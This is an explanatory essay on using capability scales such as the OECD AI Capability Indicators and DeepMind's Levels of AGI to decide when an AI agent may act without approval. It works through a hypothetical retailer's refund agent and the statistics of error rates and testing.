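# Using graded capability levels to decide when AI agents may be delegated tasks or given autonomy

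## What it means to grade, delegate and rely on an AI agent

A capability level is a step on an ordered scale that describes what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Such scales let people compare systems and follow progress without reading dozens of test results. A company, hospital or regulator could also require a certain level before giving an AI system a task or letting it act without a person approving each step. However, the decision to let a system act alone depends not only on its abilities, which the level describes, but also on how often it fails and how much harm its failures cause.

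A hypothetical online retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Its AI agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and proposes a refund or a refusal, and an employee approves each proposal before any money moves. An outside body has rated the agent level four on a five-level scale. The approvals are slow and dull, and the managers want to know whether the agent may now issue refunds without an employee's approval.

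They need to determine separately what the agent can do, how dependably it does it, and what they should permit it to do. The grade is evidence of what the agent can do, but much weaker evidence of how dependably it will handle this retailer's requests. It doesn't settle what they should permit, because that depends on the sums at stake, the amount of fraud and the law on consumer refunds, none of which the graders examined.

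### The basic terms

Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of agents in use, adopted a definition that is simpler to apply: an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. Adding a purpose gives a workable definition of an AI agent as an AI system that takes actions through software tools or machines to reach a goal. The retailer's system qualifies because it can look up orders and start payments, while a chatbot that only explains the refund policy does not.

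A capability level usually covers a broad band of abilities. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) awards a level when a system reliably shows most of the abilities described at that level. Under such a rule, an agent could reach level four and still lack an ability it needs to handle refunds, such as noticing that a customer's second message contradicts the first.

Delegation means handing an agent a particular task, with stated limits, while a person or organisation stays answerable for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes this from splitting a job into parts, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, and somebody must account for the outcome. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, that was the airline. Its chatbot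 had suggested that a grieving customer could apply for a bereavement fare after booking, which the airline did not allow. The tribunal found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and, as Mondaq reports, awarded the customer $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot had no power to pay anyone, and the owner of an agent that does would have at least as much to answer for.

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent acts without a person's involvement, and it can change while the agent's abilities stay the same. The retailer could have the agent draft refunds for an employee to send, let it send refunds below $50, or let it send them all. This choice sets the agent's permitted autonomy, which is the autonomy it is authorised to use, as distinct from what it could technically manage. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore uses separate scales for capability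 and permitted autonomy.

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, its programming agent, show people making this choice. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Some of that rise may only reflect users changing a default setting they disliked, which requires them to approve each action. Experience with the tool is a different basis for permission than a grade, and it has its own weaknesses, as the arithmetic below shows.

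Reliability is how dependably an agent performs under stated conditions, including across repeated runs and small changes of input. If one customer writes "the lamp came cracked" and another writes "lamp arrived with a crack in it", a reliable agent handles both messages the same way, today and next week. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that reliability is independent of raw capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a modest one can be very reliable within a narrow range of work. They also link the reliability an agent needs to its autonomy: an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person catches the errors, but unacceptable when nobody checks. For the retailer, a 10% failure rate would mean 1,000 mishandled requests a month.

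### Rare inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

Before removing the approval step, the managers would presumably test the agent on a sample of past requests. Such a test can miss two kinds of cases, for different reasons.

A rare input belongs to the tested kind of situation but is so uncommon that a test may include few or no examples. Suppose a customer paid for a table partly by gift card and partly by credit card, and has already asked her bank to reverse the card payment. A full refund would pay her twice. If one request in 5,000 looks like this, a random sample of 3,000 past requests has about a 55% chance of containing none, yet the retailer will receive two such requests in an average month. A large enough sample from the same files would include some.

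An out-of-distribution input is a kind of case that the test did not sample. For the retailer, an example is a photograph of damage that never happened. In *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, Xiao Jieyu (肖婕妤, 2026) describes buyers who use AI tools to make pictures of broken or spoiled goods, then claim refunds and keep the goods. A court in Hunan province convicted one man of fraud after he used forged pictures of rotten durians and other expensive fruit to get more than 100 refunds, worth over 16,000 yuan, and resold the intact fruit. If the retailer's sample comes from years before such pictures were easy to make, it contains none of them, and enlarging it from 3,000 to 300,000 cases from the same years would not help.

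Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on the test and has little to do with how common the input is in the world. Even if forged photographs appeared in one claim in twenty by the time the agent went live, they would remain out-of-distribution until someone added them to the test.

### What a run of successes can show

If the agent handles every case in the sample correctly, the managers still can't conclude that it makes no errors, because a mediocre agent will often get through a small sample without one. An agent that gets one refund in a hundred wrong has a 37% chance of handling 100 cases correctly.

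The calculation runs as follows. Let p be the probability that the agent fails on any one case. It then succeeds on one case with probability 1 − p, and on n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely the clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of p at which that likelihood has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

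p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication from a procedure and might assume it was safe. They gave the rule for samples above 30, where the approximation is good.

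With n = 100 the bound is 3%, so an agent with a perfect score on 100 cases could still make about 300 wrong decisions a month if it handles 10,000 requests. With n = 3,000 the bound drops to 0.1%, or up to ten wrong decisions a month. Each tenfold cut in the bound takes ten times as many error-free trials, so strong claims about agents require a lot of testing. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work through network interfaces, needs a few hundred runs in each test condition just to support the claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time.

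Informal rules for trusting an agent require far less. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026), who work for a company that sells controls for agents, examine the common practice of letting an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Their exact calculation shows that ten clean trials cannot exclude a failure rate of 25.9%. They explain that this is the largest rate the record fails to rule out, and a poor guess at the chance that the eleventh action goes wrong. Someone who initially treated every failure rate from zero to one as equally likely would put that chance at 1 in 12, or about 8.3%. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that people who use the upper bound as their estimate, in order to be cautious, may make worse decisions. They prefer to combine the clean record with other knowledge, which for the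 retailer might include its experience with an earlier version of the agent.

The bound applies to each action, so the risk accumulates over many actions. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent that fails on 0.5% of actions would be expected to fail five times in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the same mix of cases as later use.

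Repeated trials of software can easily fail to be independent. Imagine that the retailer's 100 trials consist of five requests, each run twenty times. If the agent does much the same thing on every repeat, the retailer has learned about only five cases, and the exact bound for five clean trials is 45%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) objects for this reason to treating developers' published safety results as simple counts of independent trials. Some of those results come from repeated runs of a single task, and others count a task once however many attempts it took. A failure rate of 0% reported without the number of trials is worse still, because no bound can be calculated from it. Errors in use also tend to cluster. An agent that has misread a clause in the returns policy will misread it for every customer whose case depends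 on that clause.

The requirement that test cases and later requests have the same mix is harder to meet. If the 3,000 test cases are a fair random draw from the requests that will arrive later, the bound of 0.1% holds for the total failure rate, including failures on cases too rare to have appeared in the test. It does not hold for each type of case separately. Mishandling every one of the gift-card cases described above adds only 0.02 percentage points to an agent's failure rate, so the agent can stay under the bound while failing those customers every time. The bound gives no protection against forged photographs, because the test cases were not a fair draw with respect to them.

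If the retailer uses its own approval records instead of a test, the mix of cases is also wrong, though less obviously. Taneja and Weber point out that a record of human-approved actions measures how often an agent fails under review, whereas the operator needs to know how often it will fail without review. If employees were quietly stopping the bad refunds, a clean record is partly evidence about the employees. Taneja and Weber know of no way to correct for this using the approval record alone. It would help to score every proposal before an employee sees it, including those later rejected, though customers may also behave differently once they learn that no person reads their claims.

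Even an accurate test of single steps may not carry over to use, because people can try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages, where the hoped-for result is that it never passes any stage. In one example, an agent has failed all ten attempts at each of four stages, and the chance of it completing the whole task in later use must stay at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the test record covers at least 169 later attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the record covers only 10. Both figures assume that success rates in the test are at least as high as those in deployment at every point. The paper calls this a transport assumption, and the test itself does not check it. The retailer faces a similar problem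 with a dishonest buyer who can reopen a claim and build on whatever the agent conceded last time.

### The cost of a failure

An error rate measures how often an agent fails, but not how serious the failures are. Two refund agents might each get one case in a thousand wrong, or ten a month. The first agent's mistakes, such as refunding a delivery charge it should have kept, each cost about $20. So do nine of the second agent's, but in the tenth it loses a decimal point and pays out $6,000 on a $60 order. The first agent's errors cost the retailer about $200 a month, and the second agent's cost about $6,120.

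A test that records only right and wrong cannot distinguish an expensive mistake from a cheap one. If the expensive mistake happens once in 10,000 cases, a test of 3,000 cases would miss it about three times in four. To be reasonably confident that it happens no more often than that, the retailer would need 30,000 trials without the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a good average. In their simulated customer-service tests, where agents could issue refunds and change bookings, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

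The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that how a task is delegated should depend partly on its reversibility, and they want stricter controls on a financial trade or an email to an outsider than on a draft. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible. That is reassuring about agent actions in general, but of little use to a retailer whose agent routinely sends money.

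The retailer can reduce the worst error without improving the agent. It can let the agent pay out no more than $100 at a time and send anything larger to an employee, who can catch a misplaced decimal point before the money is paid. The cap would not have stopped the man with the durian pictures, because his claims averaged around 160 yuan each. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor whom Xiao interviewed, proposes rules based on the claimant as well as the sum. Software would make the first decision on ordinary small claims, and people would review large orders, new accounts and customers who often ask for refunds.

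## The OECD's capability scales and the rule of most aspects

The retailer's five-level scale is invented, but real five-level scales exist. In June 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales that compare AI systems with the human abilities people use at work. The OECD wrote them mainly for policy makers, but the retailer can use them as an example of scales that give a system a level when it can do most of what that level describes.

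### How experts built the scales and rated AI

Level 1 on each scale covers abilities AI has long had, such as the retrieval behind Google Search. Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability, and the levels between mark the main steps toward it. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked on the scales over five years, ending with a review by 25 researchers in late 2024. Some reviewers judged the whole framework, and others examined single scales in their own field. The experts also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the release.

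The experts used formal tests where these existed, along with competitions and studies of individual systems, and relied on their own judgement for the rest. Language and vision have been tested for decades, but hardly any tests exist for social interaction and creativity. The evidence that an ability is "reliable" may therefore be thousands of scored answers on one scale and experts' impressions on another.

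Under the rating rule in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the capability described at a level to be ranked there. The OECD puts no number on "most" or "reliably" when it explains the rule, so nobody can calculate an upper bound on a system's failure rate from its level, as they can from a run of error-free trials using the 3/n formula.

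The table gives the nine ratings, which describe the best systems of November 2024.

| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models | Sound analytical reasoning, freedom from hallucination, dynamic learning |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models and social robots | Social perception in the models, problem solving in the robots |
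| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, for example in logistics planning | Competence outside narrow domains |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | The higher levels of human creativity |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Skill at judging their own knowledge and using unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Step-by-step learning from contact with the world |
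| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Tolerance of large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories | Skill in cluttered, changing places |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Reliable multi-step work and cooperation with people |

These ratings come from several different kinds of system, not one versatile machine. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached only level 2 in creativity. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that they got level 1 in problem solving because they hallucinated (presented false information as fact) and were brittle, though they could meet some of the requirements of level 3, such as working from a problem stated in ordinary language. A retailer whose refund agent runs on a language model would be wrong to credit it with the level 2 in problem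 solving that logistics software received.

### Two ratings under the rule

Level 3 on the language scale describes systems that reliably understand and produce meaning, reason well about logical and social matters, and handle text, speech and images. They also support many languages and adapt through repeated rounds of learning. The experts placed language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models hallucinated and could not carry out well-formed analytical reasoning or learn dynamically, but the OECD gave them level 3 because they had most of the other aspects.

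An agent could be rated level 3 in language and still make up a clause of a company's returns policy. Overlooking hallucination is therefore expensive for a company that uses an agent to answer customers.

For vision, the experts decided against the higher rating, level 4. Level 3 systems cope with some variation in lighting and in the appearance of objects. Level 4 systems would cope with large variations and use feedback on their own performance to improve. The experts found a few systems with limited level 4 abilities, but their performance was not reliable enough. The experts therefore count only the abilities that a system shows reliably, and ask whether these make up most of the level's description. The language models met this test because their reliable abilities outweighed three known gaps.

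The vision scale also covers how systems handle unfamiliar inputs. The OECD describes level 3 systems as able to cope with "known variations in data and situations". A forged photograph of a broken lamp is outside that description if nobody anticipated such forgeries when building the system. Higher levels describe more tolerance of the unfamiliar, which is useful for the retailer to know, but the description is general, and nobody has measured this tolerance for photographs that customers designed to deceive.

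The wording of a level also depends on which group of experts wrote it. The knowledge scale doesn't rule out hallucination until level 5, while the metacognition scale includes critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise these differences. For now, a manager who required "level 3" from an agent would get some assurance against made-up facts from the metacognition scale but none from the knowledge scale.

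### Most aspects, or all of them?

In the methodological chapter, the OECD defines a level more strictly. A ranking means AI can dependably reproduce "all aspects of the capability" at that level and at those below it. The OECD adds that any specific system may lack some aspects because of its design, since the scales rate the general state of the art and not the limits of particular systems.

The two statements could be reconciled if the field as a whole can do everything at the level, with different systems supplying different parts. This works for some cases, since a symbolic program can reason rigorously even if a chatbot cannot. But the OECD justified the language rating differently. It listed what language models lacked, observed that they had most of the rest, and gave them the level. On the stricter account, level 3 in language should have required a system that combined fluent language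 with sound reasoning, and the OECD named none.

The difference is small for someone following AI progress. But the retailer is judging a specific system, and under both chapters such a system can have gaps at its rated level.

The OECD is cautious about this kind of use. It suggests that the indicators can help show which levels of performance may raise ethical or safety concerns, such as autonomy in fields like warfare and health care, or decisions made without accountability. But its *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* calls the indicators "too broad for evaluating specific AI applications". For work in particular occupations, the OECD proposes discussions with the people concerned, starting with whether society wants AI to do the task at all.

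### A delegation rule built on the levels

The OECD proposes no rule for delegating tasks to AI agents or letting them act without approval. The simplest rule someone else could build on its scales would let an agent do a task alone if the agent is at or above the level the task needs.

Suppose a level has five aspects which, for refunds, are reading the claim, finding the order, applying the returns policy, calculating the amount owed, and noticing when a customer's messages contradict each other. The agent succeeds 99% of the time on each of the first four and 60% on the fifth. It performs four of the five aspects reliably, so it gets the level, and under the simple rule it may issue refunds alone.

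For a request that needs all five, and if errors on one aspect are independent of errors on another, the chance of success is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60 ≈ 0.58

The agent mishandles about 42% of such requests, and whether the failures are independent makes little difference to that figure. The chance of success must lie between 56% and 60%. The upper limit is 60% because the agent needs the fifth aspect every time. The lower limit is 56% because the five failure rates add up to 44%, which is the share of requests the agent would mishandle if no two failures fell on the same request.

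In practice, most customers do not contradict themselves. If one request in twenty needs the fifth aspect, that is 500 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests, and the agent gets about 212 of them wrong. It gets about 374 of the other 9,500 wrong. A test on a random sample of requests would show about 94% success, which may look tolerable, but the success rate for customers with contradictory messages would be only about 58%.

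The most-aspects rule also allows worse cases than this example, because it sets no minimum for aspects outside the majority. If "most" means three out of five, an agent could have two aspects at 60% and succeed on about 35% of requests that need all five. If it lacked an aspect altogether, it would fail all of those requests.

An agent can also have weaknesses in the aspects it passes. It can handle 99% of claims correctly and still get a rare type, such as the gift-card case, wrong every time.

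### The weakest-aspect rule

Under a weakest-aspect rule, an agent reaches the level only if it meets the standard on every aspect. If the standard is 95%, the refund agent fails because it scored 60% on one aspect, and employees must still approve its proposals.

This rule does give a guarantee, if a modest one. When a task needs k aspects and the agent succeeds on each with probability at least q, its chance of completing the task is at least

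1 − k(1 − q)

If an agent is 95% reliable on each of five aspects, its success rate on tasks that use all five could be as low as 75%, or about 77% if errors are independent. An agent could therefore satisfy the rule and still mishandle nearly a quarter of these requests. To reach 99% on the whole task with independent errors, it would need about 99.8% on each aspect. By the 3/n formula, demonstrating 99.8% on a single aspect takes about 1,500 trials without an error.

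The stricter rule, which rates a system by its weakest aspect, works less well when the aim is to describe AI. Level 3 in language covers speech, images and many languages as well as reasoning. A model that wrote and reasoned very well but could not process speech would stay at level 2 with far weaker systems. One persistent fault, such as hallucination, could keep a whole field at the same level for years while almost everything else improved. A government that wanted to know how AI was changing would learn very little from such a scale. The retailer might also reject a suitable agent because it could not process speech, even though the retailer's customers write and never phone.

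AI systems have very uneven abilities. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used more than 19,000 test questions to estimate eight broad abilities of six models from Google and OpenAI. The six had similar profiles. Factual knowledge, language and social understanding were consistently strong, while reasoning about objects and about how to use things was weak. Differences between abilities were much larger than differences between models. A rule that graded each model by its weakest ability would hide most of what it can do.

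The rule of "most" is therefore reasonable for describing the state of AI but poor for granting permission, because it lets strong aspects make up for a weak one. In the refund example, reading the claim perfectly does not make up for overlooking the contradiction in it.

### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

Whether strengths can compensate depends on the work, and Prunty and colleagues put the question in mathematical form. A person with a poor memory for future tasks can make up for it by careful planning. A person with excellent spatial reasoning who has never learned the movements of driving cannot drive. In their model, each ability that a task requires has a margin m, which is the agent's capability minus the task's demand on a logarithmic scale. For K abilities, and leaving aside a constant, the model combines the margins into one number:

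z = −(1/τ) × ln[(1/K) × Σ e^(−τm)]

The chance of success is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The parameter τ sets how much the weakest ability dominates. As τ approaches zero, z approaches the plain average of the margins, and as τ grows, z approaches the smallest margin.

Suppose a task needs two abilities, and the agent is three points above the demand on one and one point below it on the other. If strengths compensate fully, z is the average, +1, and the agent succeeds 73% of the time. If only the weakest ability counts, z is −1 and the agent succeeds 27% of the time. With τ = 1, z is about −0.33 and the success rate is 42%. The agent's abilities are the same in all three calculations, so two people who agree on those abilities may still disagree widely about how often it will succeed.

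Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after a simulation. They invented 20 agents with known abilities, generated test results for them, and checked how well their method recovered the abilities at each setting of τ. Because they used the same rule to generate and analyse the results, the simulation shows only that the method is consistent. They leave testing whether real work follows the rule to later research.

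To match agents with work, they asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their main activities, then averaged each agent's abilities, weighted by the answers. They caution that the resulting score compares agents with each other but doesn't test whether any of them meets the demands of the task. It also doesn't replace a pilot, much as an aptitude test doesn't replace a probationary period. Averaging would overstate the refund agent's performance too. Its five success rates have a plain average of 91% and a geometric mean of 90%, but it completes the full task only 58% of the time.

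Prunty and colleagues also argue that a less capable system with predictable failures is easier to put to use than a more accurate one with unpredictable failures. This suggests a better way to use the refund agent's results than either grading rule. If the managers know that the agent struggles with contradictory messages, they could send every claim with more than one message to an employee and let the agent handle the rest. To do this, they would need its results on each aspect, not just a single level.

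### Comparing AI levels with occupations

The OECD has compared the levels that AI has reached with the levels that work requires, in order to study jobs and education. This comparison is close to the first step of the simple delegation rule, and its results show what happens when people base further analysis on the ratings.

The OECD sketched the method in 2025 with an example from teaching. It tentatively judged that adapting lessons to students' different needs requires level 5 in language, level 4 in problem solving and level 5 in social interaction. AI had reached levels 3, 2 and 2 on those scales. The OECD planned to ask job experts for such judgements on a sample of occupations and tasks, then use statistical inference and AI-based techniques to extend them to all the work in O\*NET, a database of about 900 occupations in the United States. Finally, it would calculate the gap between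 the required levels and the levels AI had reached.

The OECD (2026) published its exposure measure on 26 May. For each occupation, it compares AI's capabilities with the job's requirements on all nine scales and combines the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A low figure means that AI is close to meeting those requirements, so the occupation is more exposed. As a rough illustration, the shortfalls in the teaching example are two, two and three levels, which add up to seven. A single total loses detail, because a gap of two might mean one level short on each of two scales or two levels short on one.

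InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) reports that office and administrative work has the smallest gap of any major group, at 0.8, and that billing clerks, bookkeepers and data entry workers are at or near zero. The gap is 2.6 for sales occupations, 5.8 for legal and teaching occupations, and 6.4 for community and social services. If AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level, exposure would spread well beyond clerical work, into computing, business and finance, and parts of management.

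Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the OECD describes the index as a measure of potential exposure. The OECD does not offer these figures as forecasts of automation or job losses. What happens to jobs will also depend on costs, how employers organise tasks, regulation and what societies choose. An employer may find that an AI system could do a clerk's work and still keep the clerk because the system is expensive to install or the law requires a person to sign.

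A zero gap is also weak evidence that an employer could hand the work to an agent, because the most-aspects rule lets AI receive a level without meeting every aspect of it. If bookkeeping needs level 3 in language and AI is rated at level 3, the gap is zero, even though the OECD gave AI that rating while noting that language models make things up. An employer would not accept made-up figures from a bookkeeper. The ratings also describe the best kind of system for each scale, so an employer might need several systems to match what the index counts as current AI.

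Other measures of exposure show how much the results depend on such choices. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compared its task labels with those of an established benchmark and found that most of the disagreement concerned tasks that AI could speed up only with software or connections that do not yet exist. The retailer's agent would be in the same position if it had no link to the payment system. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses an automation index that accounts for harm. It scores work activities from 0 to 3 for what AI can technically do and from 1 to 5 for business risk, and a high risk score rules out automation however capable the AI is. This index is closer to a rule for granting permission, but it scores general kinds of activity and does not include an error rate for any particular agent.

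### Ratings from November 2024

The OECD finished its ratings in November 2024 and planned the first update for early 2026. It postponed rating reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, until then. These models work through a problem in steps before they answer. In April 2026 the OECD presented a database of occupations built on the indicators in a conference session, *AI’s Implications for work* (2026), and the exposure measure followed in May. The project's page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, still showed no new ratings in June, and none appear to have come out since, so the gap index presumably rests on the 2024 ratings.

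AI can change a lot in two years. The International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment backed by 30 countries, began publishing updates between editions because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report to track. In Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, its team wrote that reasoning models were new when the first edition appeared and had since become "background infrastructure" for millions of people.

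At least one of the limits the OECD described is probably out of date. Its experts wrote that language models could not engage in well-formed analytical reasoning, but the only reasoning models they could judge were early ones, such as a preview of OpenAI's o1, which they found too brittle. Newer systems do better on related abilities. Prunty and colleagues found that two Gemini 3 models were clearly stronger at integrating and controlling information than the other four systems they profiled, which included GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of a model the OECD's experts had rated.

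Planning also seems to have improved. In the same profiles, the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored far above the other five on planning and simulating actions, but reasoning about objects was still one of its weaknesses.

Out-of-date ratings may lead a retailer to withhold work that a newer agent could do well, or to omit a safeguard because it believes the agent cannot do what the safeguard would prevent. For example, a retailer that still believed agents could not plan several steps ahead might see no reason to restrict what its refund agent can reach in the payment system.

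Hallucination is harder to judge from these gains. An agent that plans and reasons better may still occasionally make up a clause of the returns policy, and once employees no longer have to approve its proposals, nobody catches the mistake before the money is paid.

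## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI and the autonomy they unlock

The OECD's scales describe what AI can do but don't specify how much autonomy a system at each level should have. Google DeepMind researchers had already proposed a scheme that covers both, and it remains the best-known attempt to tie autonomy to capability levels. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, since revised) grades progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It also describes six levels of autonomy, modelled on the levels of driving automation, and estimates how capable a system would need to be for each.

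### The levels of capability

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier ideas of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and concluded that a useful definition must cover both how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can do. They measure performance against people who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. They call a system narrow if it does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

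| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the 1970s | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
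| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

To qualify for a level, a general system must reach that level's percentile on most cognitive tasks, a rule much like the OECD's. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level. They were still rated Emerging overall because they were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on facts.

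Morris and colleagues declined to set a pass mark, such as 90%, for the share of tasks that counts as "most". They expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also left open which tasks a benchmark (a standard set of tests) should contain, and whether any should be compulsory. With a pass mark of 90%, a system could fail 100 tasks in a benchmark of 1,000 and still qualify for its level, and a buyer who saw only the level would not know which tasks it had failed.

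The split between narrow and general systems is also coarse. According to Lassiter and Bent, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it in 2025 for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality instead. The retailer's refund agent, for example, is hard to classify because it may run on a general language model but have tools for only one job.

### Six levels of autonomy

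The second scale describes how people and AI divide the work. Some of its names can mislead, because "Expert" is also a capability level and "Agent" here means a fully autonomous system, a much stricter sense than an AI system that acts through tools.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Capability that makes it possible | Capability that makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | A person does everything | None needed | None needed |
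| 1, Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Emerging narrow | Competent narrow |
| 2, Consultant | AI has a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Competent narrow | Expert narrow or Emerging AGI |
| 3, Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Emerging AGI | Expert narrow or Competent AGI |
| 4, Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task | Exceptional narrow | Expert AGI |
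| 5, Agent | AI is fully autonomous | None given | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues say that capability levels "unlock" autonomy levels, meaning that at a given capability, people could possibly, or would probably, deploy and adopt a system with that much autonomy successfully. The table is therefore a forecast, not a rule for granting autonomy. New capabilities, they write, unlock ways of working "but do not determine them", and the best choice may be much less autonomy than a system could handle. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, a learner would still need one without automation, and so would someone driving in weather that stops the sensors from working.

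The forecast also makes some allowance for uneven ability. Morris and colleagues think a general system at a low level may deserve more autonomy on the tasks it does well. This is sensible, but a manager would need to know how the system performs on those tasks, which its overall level doesn't show.

The retailer's agent proposes refunds and an employee approves them, which is close to autonomy level 4. Removing the approval would move it to level 5, where the table lists only Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. That requirement seems far too demanding for some work. People have let spam filters discard email without approval for decades, because losing a newsletter does little harm. The requirement may not be demanding enough for other work, since even a 99th-percentile ranking doesn't measure how often a system fails.

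### Why a percentile is not an error rate

An agent that reaches the Expert level at refunds does at least as well as 90% of skilled clerks. How many mistakes it makes depends on how good those clerks are. If the clerk at the 90th percentile gets 1% of ordinary refunds wrong, an agent that matches her will make 100 mistakes in 10,000 requests. If the clerk at the 90th percentile for spotting forged photographs misses 30% of them, an agent can miss 30% and still reach the Expert level at that task.

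A percentile based on average performance also hides which cases go wrong. Take a very good clerk who makes mistakes on 2% of requests, scattered across all kinds of case. The agent makes mistakes on only 1% of most requests, but it fails every time a customer has paid in two currencies. If s is the share of such requests, the agent is at least as accurate overall as the clerk whenever

s + 0.01 × (1 − s) ≤ 0.02

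This holds for any s up to about 0.0101, or roughly one request in 100. At that limit, the agent would mishandle about 200 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests, the same number as the clerk. But about half of the agent's mistakes would involve customers who paid in two currencies, and every one of those customers would be affected. If a clerk made the same mistake a few times, a colleague would probably point it out.

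Morris and colleagues give a real example of this mismatch. They rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, even though it also produced illegible text and hands with the wrong number of fingers, mistakes that someone with little talent for drawing would seldom make. Those mistakes did keep it from being rated Exceptional.

Language models can be just as uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one, in ways users find hard to predict. A model that is very good on average can therefore still be difficult to use.

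Morris and colleagues expect that reaching Expert AGI would reduce the risk of a system carrying out tasks incorrectly. It would probably reduce the total number of errors, since a system at the 90th percentile should make fewer errors than a system at the 50th on the same work. But the most damaging errors may not become rarer at the same rate.

### Failures that testers never find

Morris and colleagues accept that every test leaves some tasks untried, but argue that once a system has passed most of a broad benchmark, its undiscovered failures are at some point "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant".

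Testers would keep adding new tasks to the benchmark described in "Levels of AGI". They could show that a system had not reached a level by finding things that people can typically do and it can't. If many ingenious people looked for months and found no ordinary task that the system couldn't do, there would probably be few left to find. Requiring proof of no failures at all would also rule out human employees. The retailer hires clerks after an interview and a reference, knowing that each will have gaps in ability.

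The statistical rule of three also gives their view some support. If testers drew tasks at random from real use, a long enough run without errors would put a low upper bound on the system's overall failure rate.

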